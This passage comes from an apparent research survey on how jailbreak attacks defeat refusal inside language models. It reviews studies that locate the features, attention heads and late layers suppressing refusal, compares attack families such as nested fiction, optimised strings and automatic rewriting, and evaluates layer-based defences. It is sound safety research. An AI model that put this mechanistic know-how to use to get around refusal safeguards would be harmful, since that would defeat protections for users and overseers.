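Next, Swain and Dutta used an attack in which a second language model rewrites a refused request until the target answers it. They compared each feature on the original and rewritten requests. The table shows selected features, with layers counted from zero.

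| Model | Layer | Suppression after rewriting | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 of 28 | 4.0 times | −80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | 3.2 times | −60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 of 36 | 3.3 times | −55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28 of 34 | 2.3 times | −33% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33 of 34 | 0.92 times | +16% |

Across three chat models, 20 of 30 features lost activation, and suppression rose for 19 of them. The jailbreaks didn't suppress the feature in the last row at all, even though removing it flipped 82.5 per cent of refusals, so a feature can be essential to refusal without being the one that an attack acts on.

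The before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses. The team chose refused prompts on which the feature was most active, so almost any rewriting would tend to lower its activation. Comparing these results with failed rewrites or harmless paraphrases would show how much of the drop is specific to jailbreaks. The suppression measure also leaves out other features that increase the feature's activation. In the base model Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose 3.2 to 6.6 times for all ten features tested, yet only three became less active on the prompt and several became more active.

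An intervention gives firmer evidence. With the prompt unchanged, multiplying the activations of a feature's suppressors by two, four and eight lowered the feature's own activation by 24, 35 and 42 per cent and turned 9, 18 and 29 per cent of refusals into harmful answers. Multiplying random features from the same layers by eight turned only 5 per cent of refusals into harmful answers. The suppressors can therefore cause compliance, but they write to the whole residual stream and might do so without acting through that feature.

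On a jailbroken prompt, restoring the feature or weakening its suppressors rarely brings the refusal back. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features. If a refusal needs five features, for example, removing one is enough to prevent it, but restoring one isn't enough to bring it back after a jailbreak has lowered all five. The attack could also work by other means and lower these features only as a side effect. Restoring all of them at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

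*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found a similar division among attention heads. Attack templates suppress one group, while another still carries a harm signal. Disabling eight heads from the first group raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 0 to over 95 per cent. This suggests that the second and third accounts describe the same event, in which the harm signal survives but the few components that turn it into a refusal are suppressed.

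### Seven attacks on the same models

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested seven kinds of attack on the same five models, three Llama and two Vicuna, and measured both the harm signal and the components that produce a refusal. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, its harm probes were about 99 per cent accurate on plain prompts from around layer 10 onward.

In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. Nested fiction, code-like encoding and requests nested in other tasks were still classified as safe at the last layer of Llama-2-7B. But automatically rewritten prompts, and prompts from one of two evolutionary searches, looked increasingly harmful with depth, which is the opposite of what would happen if a late layer erased a harm signal. The early "safe" classifications may mean little, since a probe trained on direct requests could classify anything in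 an unfamiliar format as safe.

Using direct logit attribution, He and colleagues also found the attention heads that push the model most strongly toward and away from refusing. In Llama-2-7B, the main refusal head is in layer 21 and the main affirmation head is in layer 26. The table shows their activity on a scale where 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful prompts, or the affirmation head's normal level on harmless ones. The last column shows the corresponding refusal head in Vicuna-7B, a Llama model with further training.

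| Prompt | Affirmation head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimised string | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Automatic rewriting | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Nested in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Code-like encoding | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
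| Evolutionary search, first method | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Evolutionary search, second method | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the affirmation head. In Llama-2-7B, optimised strings and rewriting left the refusal head at full strength and only raised the affirmation head, which looks like opposition. Nested fiction nearly silenced the refusal head, and the two evolutionary searches hardly moved the affirmation head. In Vicuna-7B, a closely related model, the refusal head stayed at full strength under four of the seven attacks, so the same attack can evidently work differently on the two models.

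He and colleagues report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe the probe scores a jailbreak and how far the jailbreak shifts the two heads. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because the team chose the words for scoring the heads by projecting the probe's direction into the vocabulary. A head that promotes those words therefore also tends to change the probe's score.

One logit lens example resembles a late reversal. On a prompt with an optimised string, refusing and agreeing words both ranked among the top five in Llama-2-7B, and the agreeing words moved well ahead in the last few layers. Other findings on optimised strings are mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' finding that such strings suppress the refusal direction and redirect the attention of heads that contribute to it. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), strings optimised against layer 18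 brought the prompt close to neutral on the refusal direction at that layer, but the prompt had moved back towards harmful by layer 32, so targeting one layer does not ensure that the effect lasts through later layers.

Results for automatic rewriting conflict too. *JailbreakScope* found the refusal head fully active, and *HARC* found an active refusal direction but a weak harm signal at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Swain and Dutta found that rewriting suppresses the features refusal depends on, but they kept only rewrites that succeeded, which may explain the difference. In *JailbreakScope*, the rewritten prompts often led the model to start with a refusal. Some jailbreaks produced a harmful answer only after a refusal, so the first token can't be used to explain why they worked.

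### Equal success by different routes

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, track this process over time using only the model's output scores. At each token, they take the average score of the highest-ranked compliant words and subtract the average for refusing words, so the result is positive when compliant words score higher. They tested four models against multi-turn manipulation, optimised strings and nested fiction, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack.

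Successful and failed jailbreaks already differed by more than one standard deviation within the first five tokens. The step at which refusal first took the lead predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.784, only slightly better than a search for refusal keywords (0.748).

To compare conditions, the team rescaled each measurement $M$, either the margin before the first token or its average during the reply:

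$$\mathrm{RP}(M) = \frac{M_{\mathrm{success}} - M_{\mathrm{harmful}}}{M_{\mathrm{benign}} - M_{\mathrm{harmful}}}.$$

Here $M_{\mathrm{success}}$ is the average for successful attacks, $M_{\mathrm{harmful}}$ for all harmful prompts, and $M_{\mathrm{benign}}$ for harmless requests in the same wrapper. A value of 0 means successful jailbreaks look like the average harmful prompt, and 1 means they look like harmless requests. Nested fiction on Llama and optimised strings on Mistral succeeded almost equally often (55.0 and 56.7 per cent), but their values during the reply were 0.84 and −0.17.

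That contrast is partly an artefact of the scale. On Mistral, harmless requests with optimised strings had a lower average margin than harmful ones, which made the denominator negative and reversed the scale.

The same paper allows a cleaner comparison because the team tested a rule that stops any reply in which refusal hasn't taken the lead by the fifth token. The jailbreaks it stopped are therefore those with no early sign of refusal. The table shows how many of the successful jailbreaks these were, calculated from the success rates with and without the rule.

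| Model | Multi-turn manipulation | Optimised string | Nested fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 28 of 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 34 | 48 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 24 | 41 of 46 | 32 of 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 11 | 13 of 20 | 23 of 23 |

Nested-fiction attacks on Llama usually showed no early sign of refusal, while optimised strings on Mistral nearly always did, though the two attacks succeeded at similar rates. Optimised strings also showed opposite patterns on Mistral and Qwen. In every successful multi-turn attack, refusal was ahead of compliance at some point in the first five tokens.

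The margin is a rough signal, and a brief dip below zero isn't necessarily the start of a refusal. It moved with the refusal direction in the hidden states as expected in 10 of 12 conditions, the exceptions being multi-turn manipulation and nested fiction on Qwen. The rule cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent without blocking answers to plain harmless questions, but it blocked 46 per cent of harmless requests in attack wrappers. Adding a check on the margin before the first token reduced that share to 12.6 per cent. So a missing early refusal signal is partly due to the wrapper and doesn't always mean the model missed some harm.

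### Which attacks fit which account

The table matches each family to the account it fits best and lists the depth at which researchers found a change. An earlier layer may have caused that change.

| Attack family | Best-fitting account | Where the change appears | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona role-play | Harm registered but not acted on, though some personas also lower the harm signal | Middle layers for harm, late layers for refusal | Moderate |
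| Nested fiction | Request looks less harmful, and refusal rarely starts | From early layers to the last | Moderate |
| Code-like encoding | Request looks less harmful | From early layers to the last | Weak, because probes may not recognise the format |
| Optimised string | Refusal suppressed or outweighed, depending on the model | Middle and late layers | Moderate, but inconsistent between models |
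| Automatic rewriting | Refusal features held down when the attack succeeds | Roughly the last fifth of the layers | Moderate for the features, weak for the cause |
| Multi-turn manipulation | Refusal starts but doesn't last | Across tokens, with no layer identified | Weak |

Optimised strings are the best candidates for jailbreaks where a refusal forms in the middle layers and later layers override it. For nested fiction and code-like encoding, the evidence differs by model. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified both as safe at every layer, so there is little sign of a refusal for later layers to override. In Vicuna-7B, the refusal head stayed largely or fully active under both. Even for optimised strings, the layer-by-layer evidence of a reversal comes from activations on a single prompt.

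## Do late layers work against refusal?

If late layers work against refusal, weakening them should make a model refuse more often. Experiments that weakened them in different ways had conflicting results. Halving the output of one late attention block made a multilingual model refuse about half of the harmful requests it had been answering, but skipping late layers in a Llama chat model made harmful answers up to five times as common. The most likely explanation is that some components in late layers promote refusal and others suppress it.

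### A writer and an opposer in the same layer

Kompella and Mahajan give the most detailed evidence that late layers work against refusal. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, to find out why models refuse some harmful requests in English but answer them in certain other languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first replace the MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of 128 small networks, and send each token through six of them. The prompts were 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, translated from English into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

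The model represents harm in much the same way in every language. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90. The English direction was longer, though, and probes detected harm about seven percentage points more accurately in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not caused by a failure to detect harm, but weaker detection could still explain part of it.

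They then compared refusals with compliant replies at the point where the model gives its verdict. The difference grew from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, but the average cosine between this difference and the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. They infer that the model detects harm in its middle layers and that a separate change in the late layers produces the refusal.

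The low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The harm direction comes from the prompt and the refusal direction from the verdict, so the two differ in token position as well as meaning. *HARC* found the corresponding directions closely aligned near layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the separation may not be general. The vectors at layer 18 are also unusually long, which probably accounts for some of the late growth.

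To find which components produce the refusal, the team applied gradient-times-activation attribution to replies in which the model refused. The experts in layer 18 contributed +9.5 to the score of the refusing word, and the attention in the same layer contributed −8.9. All other contributions were close to zero. Direct logit attribution gave the same signs, with +2.5 for the experts and −2.0 for the attention.

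The team then strengthened or weakened these parts and counted how many harmful answers became refusals. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A value of 1.09 in the table means perplexity rose by 9 per cent.

| Change to layer 18 | Harmful answers that became refusals | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention halved | 54% | 1.09 |
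| Attention cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Experts doubled | 50% (of six prompts) | 2.16 |
| Shared expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| Eight attention heads edited | 3% | 1.01 |
| Four attention heads removed | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention also caused only one refusal among 35 harmless requests, as expected if the attention works against refusal. Strengthening the writer did much more damage. Doubling the experts degraded the text, and tripling the shared expert, which processes every token, destroyed the model's fluency.

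Some results fit this explanation less well. If the attention suppresses refusal, cutting it to a quarter should restore more refusals than halving it, but it restored fewer. The heavier cut probably damaged the model too much for it to produce clean refusals. Changing the heads that seemed most responsible had no effect, but many of those replies reached the length limit before giving a verdict, so the test was weak. The paper also has no control that halves attention in a different layer.

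A more basic limit is that the attribution covers only replies in which the model refused. It shows that the opposer is active during successful refusals, but it can't show whether the opposer becomes stronger when refusal fails. Suppose the writer contributes +9.5 in English and the opposer −8.9, for a total of +0.6, and the model refuses. In Tamil, the opposer still contributes −8.9 but the writer contributes only +8.0, so the total is −0.9 and the model complies. Halving the opposer would raise the Tamil total to +3.55 and restore the refusal, even though the weaker writer caused the failure.

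Kompella and Mahajan's data on the experts fit this alternative. For each language, they listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each other language's list at layer 11, but zero to two at layer 18, about as many as expected by chance. The shared harm signal may therefore reach different experts in different languages, and some of those experts may produce weaker refusals. In that case, the problem would be disconnection, and damping attention would only compensate for it.

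A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a similar structure. It answered 28 per cent of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7 per cent in English. Its late writer contributed +10.2 and an attention block in layer 40 contributed −10.2. Damping that block left perplexity unchanged, but the paper doesn't report whether it restored any refusals, so the most important result has been shown only in Sarvam-30B. Strengthening the writer raised refusals by 24 points to 59 per cent, but strengthening it further made the text break down.

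The experiments show that a late component can suppress a refusal. None of these prompts was a jailbreak, so these experiments didn't test whether attacks exploit that component.

### When it is too late to change the outcome

Kompella and Mahajan also steered Sarvam-30B by adding the harm direction to one layer at every step of generation. The choice of layer made a large difference.

| Layer steered | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
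|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that became refusals | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

These figures are rough, since the main test at layer 10 gave 65 per cent. But the decline after layer 10 is large enough to be real, and Kompella and Mahajan take it to mean that the model decides whether to refuse or comply at around layer 11 or 12, a relative depth of about 0.6. On that view, the late layers mostly carry out that decision.

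However, the team used the same steering strength at every layer. That could weaken late steering even if the refusal decision was not yet fixed, because the added vector is smaller relative to the activations in late layers and fewer layers remain to act on it.

Another test steered layer 10 during a single pass. Measured with the logit lens, the log-probability of a refusing word rose by 1.7 at that layer, but the gain shrank to 0.6 by layer 14, and at the output the log-probability was 1.3 below its unsteered value. Late layers could be cancelling a refusal here, but a refusing word may never have been a realistic choice at that point. A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning before it refuses, and without steering, the word's log-probability at the output was already −38, a probability far below one in a trillion.

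### A fall at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that some reasoning models appear ready to refuse until just before they answer. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's vector at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the written reasoning.

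In models with poor safety records, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at a value comparable to that of safer related models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

This "refusal cliff" is a drop across tokens, not layers, so it doesn't show that late layers reversed a decision from the middle ones. The drop was larger in deeper layers, but the probe was trained on the last layer, so its scores may be less meaningful in earlier layers.

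The probe may respond to harm as well as refusal, because its refused examples were all harmful and its answered examples were all harmless. A high score during the reasoning could mean the model is processing harmful content, while a low score at the closing markers could mean it is about to answer. The cliff would then resemble the split between harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary chat models.

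The stronger evidence comes from the attention heads. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output at the closing markers through the probe to see whether it raised or lowered the refusal score. A small number of heads, scattered through the deeper layers, lowered it substantially. Setting the most suppressive 3 per cent of heads to zero reduced harmful answers to below 10 per cent. Two of the distilled models had originally given harmful answers to 31 to 32 per cent of plain requests and 19 to 38 per cent of adversarial ones.

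A few late heads seem to work against refusal, much as a few heads in GPT-J copied false labels. The size of the effect is less certain, because the team measured harmful answers with a safety classifier that would also count a garbled reply as safe. They tried to keep the text stable by rescaling the activations, and removed no more than 3 per cent of heads in this test because larger removals can make generation collapse. They also note that a head may serve several purposes and that other parts of the model can compensate for its loss.

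Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose training examples as well. If $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau and $I'$ is the score just before the answer, an example's misalignment is

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'.$$

An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7. The team fine-tuned two models on the 700 highest-scoring of about 40,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

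| Training data | Plain requests, 8B model | Plain requests, 7B model | Adversarial requests, 8B model | Adversarial requests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Full set | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The selected examples achieved most of the improvement with under 2 per cent of the data, and they lowered scores on a knowledge test slightly less than the full set did. But the team didn't compare them with 700 random examples. Safety training may need only a few examples, however they are chosen, in which case this result is weak evidence about the cliff.

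The role of the reasoning is also unclear. When Yin and colleagues cut it short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. But Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that written reasoning reinforced refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Steering reversed 39 per cent of refusals with the reasoning in place and 70 per cent without it.

### Late layers that favour another reply

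A late push towards compliance may be part of how a model starts any reply. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, used the logit lens on reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Whether a reply to a harmful request eventually refused or gave harmful instructions, the late layers raised "Okay" and "Alright" towards the top of the token ranking and pushed "Sorry" and "I" down. In the last layer, "Okay" and "Alright" together had nearly all the probability.

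The same pattern appears in the harmful answers and in the replies that went on to refuse, so it is how these models begin to reason. In the harmful answers alone, it would have looked like a late override.

The opening still affects what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the first word of the reasoning to be "Safety", harmful answers fell from 37 to 4 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49 to 20 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. So the late layers can make a harmful answer more likely by producing an agreeable first word, though that word alone doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful.

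Yang and colleagues found a sharp drop in refusal-related activation at the first generated token, whereas Yin and colleagues found the drop at the end of the reasoning. Both groups studied distilled DeepSeek models, but they measured different things. Yang and colleagues used directions from attention heads in the corresponding instruction-tuned models, while Yin and colleagues used a probe. If the directions track refusal and the probe partly tracks harm, a model could score low on the directions and high on the probe throughout its reasoning.

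Late layers can also displace a refusal by promoting a different kind of answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refused some questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity when they were open-ended, but almost never when it had to choose A, B, C or D.

The team removed the ten attention heads that most raised the scores of the four answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a typical first word of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little, so the effect is specific to these heads. The effect was small, though, and a refusal was still unlikely. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was even smaller.

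These late heads had little refusal to suppress. At layer 11 of the Llama model, the open questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.035 to 0.038 for the multiple-choice versions and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. The multiple-choice format seems mainly to stop a refusal from forming, and the late heads then increase the answer letters' lead.

### Late layers also write refusals

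Weng and colleagues found that in chat models, the MLPs' push towards refusal comes mostly from the last quarter of the network. Attention heads show a similar pattern in some models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write along a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals due to missing knowledge. The strongest of these heads were at a relative depth of 0.80 or more in the Llama and Qwen models, but were spread from 0.12 to 0.60 in Gemma.

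No single late head seems to determine whether a model refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a patching experiment that copied the output of one head at a time from an answered prompt into a refused one. The most effective heads, all in late layers, turned only three of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests into answers. None of the heads tested changed any of ten refusals of harmful requests.

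The effect of the late layers also depends on the earlier layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. For each pair, they tested the hybrids on 90 harmful requests, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the other model answered them. The table shows how many of these requests each hybrid refused.

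| Weights copied | Qwen-based pair | Llama-based pair |
|---|---|---|
| Last five layers | 13 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| First half of the network | 29 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Second half of the network | 38 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| All MLPs | 63 of 90 | 42 of 90 |

The trained late layers restored few refusals by themselves. When Zong and colleagues added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, the block covering layers 8 to 11 helped most in all six searches. The late layers could still matter. They may depend on a signal that only the trained middle layers provide, so copying them without that signal would have little effect.

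In five of the six searches, adding another block of safety-trained weights sometimes reduced refusals. The prompts were plain harmful requests, so parts of a safety-trained network can work against one another even without an attack. Each search used at most 30 prompts, so small reductions are unreliable, but copying the best subset often worked better than copying every MLP.

### What happens without the late layers

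A direct test is to take the answer from an earlier layer. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this with the 40-layer Llama-2-13B-chat and 100 requests that a language model had rewritten to sound less obviously harmful. For the first token of each reply, they sent the vector from an intermediate layer straight to the output, and the full model wrote the rest. A second language model judged whether the reply began to answer the request or showed willingness to answer it.

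The full model answered 39 per cent of the requests. The best single exit, at layer 25, answered 40 per cent, a difference of one request. When the team counted a request as answered if any exit after layer 13 answered it, the figure rose to 55 per cent. They conclude that harmful content is present in earlier layers and that safeguards at different layers stop different requests.

The pooled figure contains some evidence that late layers add refusals, since at least 16 requests that the full model refused got an answer from some earlier exit. But pooling gives each request 13 chances to get an answer, and changing the first word could tip a borderline reply either way. It evidently tipped some replies each way. No exit had a net gain of more than one answer, so the 13 exits could have added at most 13 answers if none had lost any. They added at least 16, so some exits must have failed on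 requests that the full model answered. On average, skipping the late layers for one token made almost no difference.

Skipping late layers throughout a reply had a much larger effect. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip computation on some tokens to save time. On jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, the full model gave harmful answers 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for FlexiDepth, which can skip any of layers 17 to 32, and 31.3 per cent for DiffSkip, which skips only MLPs.

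If the late layers mostly opposed refusal, skipping them should have lowered these rates. But both systems have added parts that their developers trained to preserve task performance, and that training could itself have weakened refusals, so Li and Harris also restored skipped layers one at a time. Restoring some layers reduced harmful answers, while restoring others increased them. Restoring computation while the model read the prompt helped more consistently than restoring it while the model wrote. In some cases the model's activations already showed the harmful intent, yet running or skipping one later layer changed whether the answer was safe.

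Another experiment seems to support early exit as a defence. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) attacked 32-layer Llama models that can stop after layer 15, 18 or 21. They optimised a separate string of characters against each exit and tested 50 harmful requests from each of two datasets. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, along with its scores when not under attack on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag (choosing sensible text continuations) and MMLU (knowledge). Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either.

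| Exit | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Full model | 28% | 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |

In Llama-2-7B, attack success on HarmBench was 36 per cent at layer 15 and 44 per cent in the full model. The difference is four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. The rise in Llama-3-8B, from two requests to 14, is too large to dismiss as chance.

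The early exits' resistance to attacks may reflect limited ability more than safety. Llama-3-8B scored only six points above chance on the knowledge test when it exited at layer 15, and a model that can't write a useful harmful answer will look robust. The exit at layer 18 is more interesting because it nearly matched the full model on knowledge while the attacks mostly failed. But the knowledge test only requires choosing an answer from a list, which is much easier than writing one, and the layer 18 exit still scored 21 points below the full model on text continuations. Najmuldeen and Mousavi don't report how often each exit answers harmful requests without an attack, so we can't separate refusals from incompetent replies.

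Each exit also passes the middle layer's output through an extra layer, using *Balcony* (Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a method for making models faster. The extra layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer and is trained to imitate the full model's predictions on ordinary text. An exit therefore skips many late layers but keeps a retrained version of the last one, which could bring back some of that layer's effects.

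The models Najmuldeen and Mousavi tested may never have had refusal training. The paper calls them safety-aligned but also describes them as pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The full models scored 69.1 and 73.4 per cent on WinoGrande, a reasoning test, close to the 69.1 and 73.6 that Jamialahmadi and colleagues report for what appear to be the base versions. If Najmuldeen and Mousavi also used the base versions, the late layers had no trained refusal to reverse. *SafeEvo* (2026) does report refusal rates of 15 to 48 per cent for models with only pretraining, but results from such models would be weak evidence about what happens to a chat model's refusal.

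### How the three predictions fare

If jailbroken chat models overthink as GPT-J does, readings from their middle layers should favour refusal before the late layers reverse it. There is little evidence of this. The middle layers often contain a harm signal, but that does not mean they favour refusal. The plateau in reasoning models is the closest match, but it was measured with a probe that may have confused harm with refusal. On multiple-choice questions, the middle-layer readings barely moved towards refusal. The clearest late reversal is still the one with the optimised string in Llama-2-7B, but those readings came from one prompt.

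The prediction that stopping early makes a model safer has the least evidence behind it. Early exit changed almost nothing in Llama-2-13B-chat, and skipping layers made Llama-3-8B-Instruct much less safe. The favourable result from Llama-3-8B may be due to weak exits on a base model. Wynn and colleagues found that early exit helped on most of their datasets when the context was misleading, but those tasks had short answers that a middle layer could supply.

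The idea that removing a few late components can restore refusal has better support. Suppressing 3 per cent of heads made reasoning models give far fewer harmful answers, including on adversarial prompts, and halving one attention block restored many refusals in Sarvam-30B. But changing individual heads had no effect in Sarvam-30B, and removing ten heads had only a small effect on multiple-choice questions. Swain and Dutta also rarely restored a refusal by weakening the features that suppressed it.

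Even the positive results don't establish that a jailbreak caused the opposition to refusal. The component that opposed refusal in Sarvam-30B was active even when the model refused, and the distilled reasoning models favoured "Okay" whether or not they refused later. A test would need to compare the same components on jailbreaks that succeed and jailbreaks that fail. If the components oppose refusal equally strongly in both cases, the attack must succeed by changing something else.

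## Interventions by layer: detection, steering and repair

Each way of losing a refusal suggests a different fix. If late layers erase or dilute the harm signal, a defence can read it in earlier layers. If a component suppresses refusal, weakening that component should restore the refusal. If the model recognises harm but doesn't act on it, steering or training could strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. But a fix can work even if the assumption behind it is wrong. A detector in the middle layers can block a jailbreak whatever the later layers do, and strong enough steering towards refusal can compensate for almost any failure.

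### Voting across the earlier layers

In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) describe a jailbreak defence that reads a model's early and middle layers. They first plotted 60 harmless prompts, 60 harmful prompts and 60 effective jailbreaks in two dimensions, layer by layer. At layer 6 the jailbreaks lay close to the harmful prompts. By layer 12 they had moved slightly towards the harmless prompts, and in the last layers they moved much further.

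The drift looks like erasure or dilution of the harm signal, but it could also occur because the late layers specialise in predicting the next word. A successful jailbreak and a harmless request both lead the model to open its reply agreeably, so their vectors should converge in those layers even if the harm signal is intact.

The team then tested whether classifiers trained on early layers can identify the harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse. They used 5,082 prompts from a public demo of Vicuna, of which 384 were harmful. Llama-2-7B refused 302 of the harmful prompts and Vicuna-7B refused 140. At each of the 32 layers, the team trained classifiers to separate the refused prompts from harmless ones, then applied them to harmful prompts that the model had answered. Up to layer 12, the classifiers were more than 80 per cent accurate for both models, and those at later layers were less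 accurate. The description suggests that this accuracy covers only harmful prompts, in which case it doesn't measure how often the classifiers wrongly flag harmless ones.

The defence itself uses a simpler classifier. For each layer, it stores the average vector of the refused prompts and the average vector of the harmless ones. When a new prompt arrives, layer $i$ casts a vote $c_i = 1$ if the prompt's vector is closer to the refused average by cosine distance, and $c_i = 0$ otherwise. The model refuses if

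$$\sum_{i=1}^{24} c_i > t,$$

where the threshold $t$ is 12 for Vicuna and for a third model, Guanaco-7B, and 11 for Llama-2. The sum covers the first 75 per cent of the layers, so the defence doesn't rely on early layers alone. In Vicuna a refusal takes at least 13 votes, which means the first 12 layers can't trigger one without help from deeper layers.

Although its name stands for "early exit generation", the defence stops the model before the first word and returns a fixed refusal, rather than writing text from an intermediate layer. This avoids the incoherent replies that early exit can cause in chat models.

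The team made 750 jailbreak prompts from 50 harmful questions using ten attack methods, and tested them along with 300 harmless requests. All results are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Harmless requests answered, no defence | Harmless requests answered, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.3 | 8.4 | 95.7 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1 | 5.7 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
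| Guanaco-7B | 67.7 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

Attack success fell by about 85 per cent on average, but the models also refused two to seven more of every hundred harmless requests. All three models date from 2023, so the result may not carry over to current ones.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. The defence stopped every persona attack on Vicuna, but one automatic rewriting method still succeeded 30 per cent of the time there and 40 per cent on Llama-2. When the team rebuilt the averages for Vicuna using all the harmful prompts, including those the model had answered, the rewriting method's success rate fell from 30 to 1 per cent, but that of an evolutionary search rose from 0 to 61 per cent. A single average for "harmful" evidently can't represent every kind of attack.

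In two examples, Zhao, Dou and Huang replaced the harmful question in a jailbreak prompt with a harmless one. The number of votes fell from 20 to 7 in the first and from 19 to 10 in the second. The defence therefore responds to the content of the request, but also to the jailbreak text around it, because two more votes would have blocked the second harmless prompt.

Their evidence for stopping at 75 per cent of depth is modest. Including all the layers raised average attack success on Vicuna by 5 per cent, with the share of harmless requests answered held near 90 per cent. The method still reduced attack success substantially whatever share of the layers they used. This suggests that the late layers add some noise to the vote, but it isn't strong evidence that they lose the signal.

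Later detectors also combine layers, but in different ways. SALO, for instance, looks for the strongest response at any token, and Sentinel picks layers that react differently to rewording.

### Skipping or outweighing what opposes refusal

Halving one attention block in Sarvam-30B and removing a few heads in distilled reasoning models restored many refusals, but these changes affect every prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) intervene only when a prompt looks like a jailbreak, and only in the layers where it looks most like one.

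They first record each layer's output on labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A method called tensor decomposition, which finds a small number of recurring patterns in a large block of data, gives 20 patterns per layer. If the columns of $W_\ell$ hold these patterns and $x_\ell$ is the layer's output on a new prompt, a classifier estimates the probability of a jailbreak as

$$p_\ell = \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot W_\ell^\top x_\ell + b_\ell\big),$$

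where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Wherever this probability exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer's output. A second version skips only attention.

The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal training someone had removed.

| What the model skips | Jailbreaks stopped | Jailbreaks that still worked | Harmless prompts answered | Harmless prompts disrupted |
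|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs | 78 | 22 | 94 | 6 |
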